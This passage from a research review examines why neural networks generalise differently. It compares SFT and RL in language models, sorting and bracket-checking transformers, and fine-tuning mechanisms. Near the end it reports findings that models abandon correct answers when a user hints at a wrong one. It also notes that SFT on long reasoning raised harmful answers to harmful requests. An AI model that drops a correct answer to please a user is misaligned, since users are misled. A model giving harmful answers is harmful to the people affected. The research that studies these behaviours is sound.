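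The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct syntax trees (sentence structures, ignoring vocabulary) in copying data that were entirely centre-embedded. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the networks didn't adopt a general rule. With only one tree, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to questions built like the copying examples but did no better than guessing on very different ones. With between 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably applied the hierarchical rule to all the out-of-distribution questions.

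This last result fits the division-of-labour view, because more variety made the same rule work on more inputs. But the kind of sentence in the copying examples determined which rule the network learned, whereas on that view the objective should determine it.

### Which tokens the network has to predict

Qin and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work that credited the objective or the architecture, but the two sets of results are compatible. The data in Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of objectives included centre-embedded copying examples, without which Qin and colleagues' networks never learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues in turn used the objective that had worked most consistently. Putting the results for English questions together leaves one combination untested:

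| What the loss scores | With centre-embedded copying examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and output | Usually hierarchical, depending on the mixture | Never hierarchical in 50 runs per dataset |
| Output only (prefix) | Hierarchical in 3 of 5 runs at the best depth | No prefix model |

The two factors may work through the same mechanism. Suppose a language model is given *My walrus who doesn't sing*. To predict the next word, it must detect that the main verb is still missing, so another auxiliary must follow, and that *walrus* is singular, so the auxiliary must be *does* or *doesn't*. If the four auxiliaries are equally common, using the subject's number reduces the loss on that word from 1.39 to 0.69. After *My walrus does move the dogs that do wait*, the main verb has already appeared and the sentence can end. A network that distinguishes these two cases has learned much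 of what it needs to find the main auxiliary in a question.

If the loss covers only the output, the network still receives the centre-embedded statement and has to reproduce it, but it can do so correctly by copying, without identifying the main verb. Masking the loss on the input therefore removes the most obvious training pressure to analyse the sentence, as masking might also have done for the walks in the shortest-path models. If this is right, language modelling helps by making more of the data's structure a prediction target, and it should help only when the data contain that structure.

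In *who doesn't sing*, the auxiliary agrees with *walrus*, so the network could predict the number of the next auxiliary by matching the last one. In a clause like *that the newts do like*, the auxiliary agrees with a different noun, so matching would fail. Qin and colleagues found that the two kinds of clause were equally effective at producing the hierarchical rule in questions, so tracking whether the main verb has appeared may matter more than tracking its number.

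Neither paper tests the explanation directly. Ahuja and colleagues changed whether the statement counted in the loss but kept the same copying examples in the prefix models. Qin and colleagues varied the copying examples and always scored the whole sequence. The three successful twelve-layer prefix models are evidence against a strict version of the explanation, since their loss excluded the statement. Copying long sentences with repeated words may itself encourage some analysis of structure, especially in deeper networks, but nobody has shown this.

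A crossed experiment would train networks on several mixtures of copying examples, both with the statement scored and with it masked. If the explanation is correct, masking should lower accuracy most when the copying examples are mainly centre-embedded. When 99 per cent are right-branching, accuracy is already zero and masking can't lower it, so the experiment would also need intermediate mixtures. Even with 50 runs per combination, the difference between success rates of 60 and 76 per cent would have a standard error of about 9 points.

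Scoring the statement also increases the number of scored tokens, which could help for reasons unrelated to syntax. One could separate these effects by scoring the statements only in the copying examples or only in the question examples. The statements in the question examples are never centre-embedded, so scoring them alone should do little to help the model learn the hierarchical rule. If it helped as much as scoring the copied statements, the explanation would be wrong.

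The reverse test would keep every statement masked but change the copying task so that the network can't solve it by copying alone. For example, the input could have blanks in place of the auxiliaries, and the network would have to write the full sentence with the correct singular or plural auxiliaries. If prefix models then learned the hierarchical rule as often as language models do, changing the data would have had the same effect as changing the objective, because both changes make the network predict words that depend on the sentence's structure.

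## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in large language models

Ahuja and colleagues could change the loss while training on the same sentences. In large language models, switching from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reinforcement learning (RL) usually changes the data too, because RL trains a model on its own answers. In the best-known comparison, researchers concluded that SFT leads models to memorise while RL helps them generalise. Three later papers attribute much of the difference to the SFT data and the length of training.

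### A card game and a street map

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a language model that also accepts images, on two tasks. In the first, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's number exactly once. During training, a jack, queen or king counts as 10, so the cards 2, 4, 6 and king can give 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. In the test, the three face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needs a different equation, such as 13 × 2 − 6 + 4.

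In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learns to give its moves as compass directions, such as *northeast*, but the test requires relative ones, such as *slightly left*. In both tasks, the model has to adapt to a new rule.

Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. They trained models on black suits and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in New York and tested them on routes in cities around the world.

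Every comparison began from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that had already received some SFT. One copy then received more SFT and another received RL, using the same amount of computation. The table gives percentage accuracy on the changed inputs. For the streets with a new rule, accuracy is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Change | Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
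|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New rule | Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New rule | Streets, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New rule | Streets, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New images | Cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New images | Streets | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score rose after RL and fell after SFT. But the gains under the new card rule were small, and the model still failed on about 85 per cent of hands after RL. Much of the contrast comes from how far the SFT scores fell, especially on the streets described in text. The score of 1.3 per cent there suggests that the model kept answering in compass directions, which the new rule doesn't allow. If it had only become worse at navigation, it would still have chosen the right direction sometimes.

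Part of RL's gain also depended on feedback. A program checked each attempt, and the model could try again with its earlier attempts and the program's reports in its input. With equal computation, RL raised accuracy under the new card rule by 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking and by 5.99 with ten.

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured answers from which the checking program couldn't extract anything to reward. Using SFT first stabilised the format. After too much SFT, however, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. The comparison is therefore between SFT alone and a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL.

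When the cards were shown as images, SFT also made the model worse at recognising them. Chu and colleagues suspect that the loss contains many more reasoning tokens than tokens naming cards, so training puts too little weight on recognition. They didn't test this, but a simple test would be to give the card tokens more weight in the loss.

### Models that ignore a line of the prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why SFT models fail under new rules. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a grid. In Sokoban, the training prompts always called the four moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4, and explained the new names. After SFT on correct moves without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 98 and 92 per cent of familiar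 puzzles, but none with renamed moves.

To find out what had gone wrong, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version of the test. The prompt still gave the new names, but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The two models now scored 93 and 90 per cent. They could still solve the puzzles but ignored the line that defined the moves. That line had been the same in every training example, so ignoring it would not have changed the loss.

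Lin and colleagues then replaced the four names with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt, keeping the loss function the same. Success with renamed moves rose from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent, and scores on the fake test fell to zero. Changing the data replaced a procedure that ignored the definitions with one that used them.

Varied prompts didn't help with harder problems, so Lin and colleagues also added worked reasoning to the answers. They generated it with Qwen3-8B, another language model, after training that model on each task with RL, and kept only the solutions that were correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

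| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards 11–13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 84–92 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 22–80 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both | 97–100 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 55–76 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

With both changes to the data, SFT did better than RL on all four tests. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because its worked reasoning came from a model trained with RL. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, which makes all the figures optimistic. Some of the RL baselines were weak. Llama solved only 43 per cent of familiar Sokoban puzzles after RL, so its failures on new ones are weak evidence about generalisation. On five-card hands, Llama did better after RL (37 per cent) than after the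 best SFT (23 per cent).

The RL models appear to have trained only on the standard instructions, yet Qwen solved more than half of the puzzles with renamed moves. A fixed prompt therefore harms RL much less than it harms SFT on bare answers. But the RL models had first received ten steps of SFT on worked reasoning, so SFT with worked reasoning is the closer comparison. SFT with worked reasoning did about as well as RL when the new names were letters or numbers, and worse only when they were arbitrary symbols. Much of RL's apparent robustness to new instructions may therefore come from writing out the reasoning before the answer.

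### Stopping too early

SFT on worked reasoning can also look worse than it is if researchers test it too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several base models (pretrained models without instruction tuning) on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, keeping only correct answers. After one pass through the data, they reproduced the usual finding that mathematics improves greatly while other abilities improve little or get worse. They then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps, testing the models along the way.

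| Test of Qwen3-14B-Base | Before SFT | Step 20 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 95.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

By the end of SFT on mathematics, the model had improved on all four tests, although at step 20 it scored lower than before training on all of them, including mathematics. Its programming answers grew from about 800 tokens to 22,000 at step 40, then shrank to 12,500. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first imitates the length of the reasoning and only later learns to use it productively. Some early answers may also have failed because they reached the 32,768-token limit.

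Recovery depended on the training answers. Every model in the next table learned from about 20,000 examples with the same loss and schedule, and the models in rows two to four learned from the same questions.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long worked reasoning and solution | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
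| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about the number puzzle Countdown | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Changing only the answers moved programming accuracy from well below its starting level to well above it. The Countdown data contain only simple arithmetic, yet training on them improved mathematics performance more than training on solutions to real mathematics problems that lacked long reasoning. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned general habits, such as checking a step or going back to try another approach, and could use them on unrelated problems.

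Smaller models benefited much less from identical training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base became slightly worse at mathematics, programming and science, and some of its answers repeated the same check dozens of times until they reached the token limit. SFT on long reasoning also raised the share of harmful requests to which the 14-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer, from 20.0 to 53.7 per cent. SFT without the long reasoning raised it only to 23.3 per cent.

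Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on the same questions and for the same number of updates. The SFT model scored higher in mathematics, programming and science, with 63.3 per cent against 51.2 in science. But it learned from a larger model's answers, while the RL model learned only from its own, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. Ren and colleagues therefore don't claim that SFT is better in general.

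### Matching the number of answers

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually give SFT one correct answer to each question, while RL generates several, so RL often trains on many times more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this difference in data explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve other benchmarks, in areas such as science, planning and reasoning in other languages. RL raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8.

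The answers used for SFT came from both the finished RL model and Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The number of answers increased in stages. The first stage had one correct answer per question. A later stage had as many correct answers to each question as the RL run had produced, 39,623 in all. The last stage also included as many wrong answers as the RL run had produced, for a total of 138,264 answers.

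| Training answers | SFT on the RL model's answers | SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| As many answers in total as RL | 43.7 | 36.7 |

SFT came close to RL when both used the same number of correct answers, and SFT on the RL model's answers equalled RL when both used the same total number of answers. A mixture in which 10 per cent of the answers came from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4. Hou and colleagues describe this as better than RL, but the difference of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error, and they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. The two methods are best regarded as equal here.

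More than 70 per cent of the answers in the largest dataset were wrong. Including them improved the SFT scores, even though SFT trains the model to imitate them, whereas RL makes them less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. If so, the correctness of the final answer is a poor measure of how useful an example is for generalisation.

Two of the benchmarks may account for part of the original gap. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score at least 10 per cent. The model fine-tuned on one correct Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1 per cent on it and 0.8 per cent on a related test, MMLU-Pro+, probably because the scoring program couldn't read its answers or because they never reached a conclusion. Leaving out these two benchmarks reduces RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers from 8.8 points to 3.0, and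 its lead over SFT on the RL model's answers from 5.0 to 1.6. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning could therefore come from failures to finish an answer in the expected form, the same problem that SFT solved for Chu and colleagues.

Training length may also matter. Hou and colleagues made a single pass through each dataset, so larger datasets also meant more training steps. With one answer per question, this was about as short as the training after which Ren and colleagues found poor generalisation. To separate the effect of training length from that of the number of distinct answers, Hou and colleagues also made several passes through smaller sets of answers, keeping total computation about the same. General reasoning was worse than with the full dataset, so having more distinct answers helps in itself.

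Ren and colleagues found the reverse in a similar test. Training with eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9 per cent in science, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass through 20,000. The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Ren and colleagues' models each processed 20,000 examples, counting repeats, and may still have been learning to fit long reasoning, which repetition makes easier. Hou and colleagues' models processed about 138,000, by which point a lack of variety could have become the main limitation.

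### What remains of RL's advantage

With the total number of answers held equal, SFT scored 7.0 points higher when the answers came from the RL model instead of Qwen3-14B. Switching from SFT to RL added another 0.1 points. On these benchmarks, the source of the answers therefore mattered far more than the training method.

This doesn't make RL unnecessary, because the best answers for SFT came from a model already trained with RL, as did the worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. Both results show that SFT can transfer what RL has found, but not that SFT could have found the same solutions without RL. RL may still have the important advantage of producing suitable training data without a stronger model to imitate.

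One possible reason is that RL uses on-policy data, meaning answers produced by the model being trained. Hou and colleagues' comparison tests this only approximately. The RL model's answers are probably closer than Qwen3-14B's to what the base model would write, but the base model didn't write them, and the answers stayed fixed as the model changed during training.

A better test would be to save every answer from an RL run, then use SFT to train a second copy of the starting model on the correct ones, in their original order. Hou and colleagues gave SFT and RL the same number of correct answers per question, but not the same answers. With a simple 0-or-1 reward, the policy-gradient identity implies that SFT and RL would make almost the same updates at first. If the second copy generalised as well as the RL-trained model, the correct answers would explain RL's advantage. If it did worse,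 the likely causes would be RL's negative weight on wrong answers and the different weights it gives to different questions.

Those weights can be substantial in GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of answers to a question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If a fraction $q$ of the answers is correct, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Ignoring some practical adjustments, such as limits on the size of each update, the average update is

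$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]\Big)$$

GRPO concentrates on questions of medium difficulty without anyone selecting them. It scales a question's update by 0.5 if the model gets the question right half the time, and by 0.14 if the model gets it right 2 or 98 per cent of the time. If the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, every answer's weight is zero and the question has no effect. With groups of eight answers, this happens about 85 per cent of the time for a question with a 2 per cent success rate.

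*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes that this kind of selection explains part of RL's advantage in models that process images and text, and filters the SFT data to reduce the gap. If so, filtering the data can again provide some of the benefit of the RL objective without using RL.

Other researchers have studied on-policy data mainly to prevent forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite Howard Chen and colleagues' *Retaining by Doing* (2025) for the finding that on-policy data help a model keep its earlier abilities. They also describe on-policy distillation, an SFT-like method that trains on the model's own outputs and reduces forgetting with less computation than RL. This suggests on-policy data can be useful without an RL loss. But as Ren and colleagues point out, retaining old abilities is different from acquiring new ones that generalise.

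Another proposed explanation is that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. The penalty improved performance with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and it sometimes made the model slightly worse on familiar or harder problems. Staying close to the original model may be part of RL's advantage.

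### Whether the strategy changes

Nearly all the evidence in this dispute is accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, which measures robustness but seldom identifies the algorithm a model uses. A model that scores higher after RL might be using a new procedure, using its old one more reliably, or finishing more of its answers. None of the four main papers compares SFT and RL models by ablation or activation patching.

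The fake test is the clearest exception, because it distinguishes between two procedures that give different answers. Applying it to Chu and colleagues' street task would only require scoring the SFT model's answers as compass directions and checking whether its accuracy recovers. If it does, the model's navigation procedure is intact, and SFT has damaged only its use of the rule.

Hou and colleagues looked for differences in strategy by having another language model label the mathematical methods in each answer. They found 138 methods, many of them rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. They then trained a model on answers that used only common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. A model trained on unfiltered answers used rare methods 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. This is good evidence that the data affect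 which methods a model writes down and how successfully it uses them.

They also analysed a one-layer transformer in which each question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to a different clue. In the OOD test, only one clue appears. SFT generalises to answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to a question, but succeeds at most half the time on those that make up $1/K$ or less. RL learns all $K$ answers equally well, because each earns the same reward. The RL result depends on the model initially paying equal attention to every clue. A pretrained model usually uses some methods more than others, and since RL reinforces the correct answers a model already gives, it might well strengthen the most used method and weaken the others.

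Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as *wait* and *let me check* as signs of backtracking and checking. At the end of training, correct programming answers contained 6.7 checking phrases per thousand tokens, compared with 4.0 in incorrect ones. Checking may have led to the correct answers, but easier problems may also leave more room for checking. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that these counts don't explain the mechanism.

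Researchers can investigate further by editing a model's written reasoning. They could insert an error into an intermediate step, let the model continue, and see whether it repeats the error, corrects it, or gives the right final answer without using that step. Running this test on SFT and RL models with similar accuracy would help show whether the two kinds of training produce different procedures.

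## Why models with the same objective and data can learn different algorithms

Training begins from random parameters and usually takes the examples in a random order. These random choices can matter a great deal. With some mixtures of English sentences, networks trained with the same objective and data ended up following opposite rules. Most comparisons of objectives or datasets, however, attribute the difference between two networks to what the researchers deliberately changed.

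### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, isolated the effect of the initial parameters. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, always with the training data in the same order. For example, a network given *7 2 9 4* and a separator has to write *2 4 7 9*. At each step, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. The networks had one attention head per layer and no positional encodings, and they learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly.

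Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list, others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between. The researchers call networks that can sort without the second layer single-stage and the rest two-stage. On lists longer than 16, two-stage networks still sorted almost perfectly, while single-stage networks failed.

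The explanation involves the gaps between numbers. If $K$ different numbers come from the range 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With a range of 1 to 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and 2 for a list of 128. If the list contains all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. Longer lists therefore contain many more numbers that are close together.

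Single-stage networks have trouble with close numbers even at the training length. They couldn't sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55. At each step, their attention covers the correct number and some slightly larger ones, about 3.6 numbers in all, and the rest of the network apparently selects the right one. Each attention layer in a two-stage network covers only about 1.5 numbers.

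This weakness has almost no effect on the training loss. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 32 numbers, the single-stage networks got 89 per cent of steps right on consecutive numbers, while the two-stage networks got every step right. But only about one in 10³⁹ random lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 256 is a run of consecutive numbers.

Two-stage networks seem to work because their layers specialise. Without the second attention layer, most could still find the next number when it was exactly one higher, but not when the gap was large. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each layer's attention onto a wrong number. For gaps of 20 or more, doing this to the second layer nearly always changed the output, but changing what the first layer sent directly to the output almost never did.

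The first layer also appears to set an upper limit on the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer's attention onto a larger number, the second layer usually attended to a number between the current one and that larger one.

Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which solution the networks learned by changing the size of the initial parameters. When they drew the parameters at random with a typical size of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising the size to 0.013 in the second layer alone made every network two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer alone made none two-stage. A plausible reason is that larger initial parameters give a layer larger gradients, so it learns sooner. Once the first layer has solved the task, little error remains to train the second.

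Data still affected robustness. Even single-stage networks sorted consecutive numbers perfectly when trained on lists of 64 numbers, where small gaps are common. This fits the division-of-labour view, because more small gaps in the data made a mechanism more robust without replacing it. Since the loss multiplies frequency by weight, giving small gaps more weight might have the same effect with lists of 16.

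### When the extra layer makes a network less robust

Networks that used both layers did better at sorting, but not at every task. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to output only the smallest number in a list, with numbers from 1 to 4,096 and repeats allowed. Training again produced both single-stage and two-stage networks, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

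Two-stage networks fail when many numbers are close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists grow. Single-stage networks do better on those lists but worse on some lists that contain duplicates.

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that duplicates are hard because attention weights are proportional to exponentials of scores. Suppose the minimum has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next smallest number has score $a_2$. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

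$$e^{a_1}>n\,e^{a_2},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad a_1-a_2>\ln n$$

With eight copies, the scores must differ by more than 2.1. A second layer may help a network make such fine distinctions, but this doesn't help much on longer lists if crowding near the minimum is the more common problem.

A third task was to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits into a remaining sum. Here, networks that relied more on the second layer also tended to generalise better, but the correlation was weaker than for sorting, and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

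Even within sorting, the link between mechanism and robustness depends on the number of attention heads and the length of the training lists. Single-stage networks also handled longer lists when each layer had two attention heads. Two-stage networks trained on lists shorter than 16 varied widely in how well they generalised, and none did so perfectly.

A network's robustness therefore depends on which inputs its mechanism gets wrong and how common they are in the new setting, not just on the type of mechanism. On the grid, a network that keeps recomputing its position from direction tokens isn't necessarily more brittle than one that stores coordinates, because the coordinates may cover only the training grid's four rows and columns.

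### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

The sorting networks differed only in their initial parameters. Li and colleagues varied both the initial parameters and the order of the training examples for their 270 bracket classifiers, which were almost perfect on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. They used 18 settings, combining one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters throughout training. For each setting, they trained 15 classifiers, one for each combination of five sets of initial parameters and three orders of the same examples.

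Both sources of randomness mattered about equally. In extreme cases, changing only one shifted accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

Depth and weight decay also affected which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned to check nesting, and 61 of the 66 networks that counted perfectly had one layer. Most two-layer networks came close to the nesting rule, while three-layer networks varied the most. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more common in those with two. If weight decay favours simpler rules, then which rule is simpler must depend on the architecture.

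Li and colleagues also suggest why some networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket, a rule they can't have used on familiar ones. A circuit for this rule may form early in training, and the network may then learn to override it only on familiar strings. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up following the rule on unfamiliar strings, which makes sense if weight decay removes circuits that no longer help. Many other one-layer networks seemed to do the same for part of their training. Early training can therefore have lasting effects that don't show in a network's final score on familiar data.

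The researchers then asked whether a network's behaviour on familiar strings reveals which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. They defined the depth at each position as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In *())(*, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is badly nested exactly when its depth falls below zero at some position.

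In some networks with two or three layers, an attention head separated positions with negative depth from the rest. Networks in which at least one head did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, even when compared with networks that had the same number of layers and the same weight decay. For every combination of those settings that allowed both outcomes, the median network without such a head followed the nesting rule less closely than about three-quarters of the networks with one.

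The heads that predicted the rule did not always help to carry it out. Some always attended more to positions with negative depth. When Li and colleagues flattened all the attention patterns, networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect. Other heads attended to negative or non-negative positions depending on the depth at the end of the string, and networks with these heads followed the rule more closely after flattening. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

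The presence of an attention head can therefore predict that a model follows a rule, even when the head hinders the model in applying it. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads either arise as a side effect of learning to check nesting or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, the correlation can help predict a network's behaviour but doesn't show how the network produces it.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used circuits to predict how well 48 image classifiers would generalise to a new style of image. They trained the classifiers on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. For each class of object, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit that a network used in each training style. A network's score was the average similarity of the same class's circuits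 across styles, minus the average similarity of different classes' circuits. This score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations.

This supports the idea that internal structure can predict robustness, but only partly supports the bracket result. Only one of the four architectures was a transformer. The networks differed in architecture, training objective and regularisation, but Banerjee and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed. Networks trained with the same objective had similar scores, so the measure may partly reflect how a network was trained. It is still unknown whether the measure can distinguish networks that differ only in their seed.

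### Which strategy comes first

The algorithm a network uses can also depend on when training stops. Some of Gibson and colleagues' networks generalised to new Markov chains for a while before switching to memorising. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, studied what determines the order in which such strategies appear.

In one task, each of 1,623 handwritten characters has a label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two characters with their labels, and the network must label a new drawing of one of them. It can copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its parameters. The researchers varied how often the true labels changed during training and how often the prompt's labels were correct.

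To find out which strategy a network was using, they gave it prompts whose labels came from a different assignment. They then measured its error $E_{\text{copy}}$ relative to the answer implied by the prompt and its error $E_{\text{recall}}$ relative to the current training label. Their score is

$$S=\frac{E_{\text{recall}}}{E_{\text{copy}}+E_{\text{recall}}}$$

It is close to 1 for a network that copies and close to 0 for one that recalls.

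Ku and colleagues took their prediction from evolutionary biology, where stable environments favour fixed traits and changeable ones favour flexible traits if reliable cues are available. The networks mostly fitted this pattern, relying on recall when labels were stable and copying from the prompt when labels changed but the prompt was reliable. But they kept copying when the prompt was always right, even if the labels never changed. Both strategies work perfectly in that case, so neither has a long-run advantage.

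The order in which networks learned the two strategies depended on the task. When labels never changed but prompts were imperfect, networks first copied from the prompt and later switched to recall. In another task, they had to predict a point on a wave from ten other points, and each training wave resembled the one before. They first relied on an approximate wave stored in their parameters and only later made good use of the prompt.

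Ku and colleagues argue that the strategy that is easier to learn appears first, even if another is better in the long run. Copying a label requires only matching two characters, whereas recall requires memorising 1,623 labels. For waves, storing one approximate curve is easy, but fitting a curve to ten points requires learning a regression procedure. The researchers measured how hard each strategy was to learn by its total loss over 50,000 training steps under conditions that strongly favoured it. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower total loss appeared first.

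This measure is somewhat circular, because a strategy that networks learn quickly will usually have a low total loss. In a better test, Ku and colleagues made recall easier to learn by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with very stable labels and prompts that were right 95 per cent of the time. The networks began by recalling labels and later switched to copying, whereas with all 1,623 characters they had favoured copying from early on.

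Two objectives might lead networks to the same strategy at different speeds. A researcher who tests both networks at only one point in training could mistake this difference in speed for a lasting difference in strategy. Testing checkpoints saved throughout training would help distinguish these cases by showing whether either network was still changing, though it wouldn't rule out a later switch in strategy.

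### Whether fine-tuning replaces a mechanism or adapts it

When a trained network continues training on a new task, it starts from a mechanism that already works on the old task rather than from random parameters. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose original abilities they knew. They created some of these transformers with a program that converts code into transformer parameters, and trained others on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

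Suppose a network that can count the *a*s in a string is fine-tuned to count the *b*s. If every new training string has exactly three more *b*s than *a*s, the network can keep its old counter and add three. This gives the correct answer of five for a string with two *a*s and five *b*s. It also gives five for a string with two of each, which is wrong, so reusing the old counter would make the new solution brittle.

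Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually added a small "wrapper" of this kind around an existing ability. Removing a few weights or neurons could often restore the original behaviour, and a little further training on the old task revived abilities that seemed lost. Their fine-tuning learning rates were often ten to a thousand times lower than those in the original training, so the results don't show what fine-tuning at higher rates would do.

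*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar view as dominant for large language models, namely that SFT mainly draws out abilities a model already has. This view is based partly on the finding that about a thousand examples can be enough to align a model well.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, give more direct evidence. They studied why language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." Resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these changes in three models, compared with at most 8 per cent for eight random heads.

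Most pretrained models already followed the hints in plain text, before any fine-tuning. Tests in a chat format make it look as if fine-tuning creates this behaviour, because most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers for a hint to change.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the resulting model followed hints at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads that the researchers had identified in another fine-tuned version of Llama reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the changes. The small dataset therefore seems to have activated an existing circuit in a new format.

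The final RL stage increased the effect of hints on the answer in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, the researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. For hints like the one above, this moved each model 61 to 73 per cent of the way towards the other. These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads play only a modest role in free-form answers.

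Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes more than this. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at once. The autoencoders were fitted to the model before fine-tuning and served as a fixed standard for comparison. The overall geometry of the activations barely changed during fine-tuning, but the features changed substantially, so activations that look similar overall can still differ considerably. Features for computer code changed even when the training had nothing to do with programming. This doesn't show that the models learned new algorithms, and autoencoders fitted to the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

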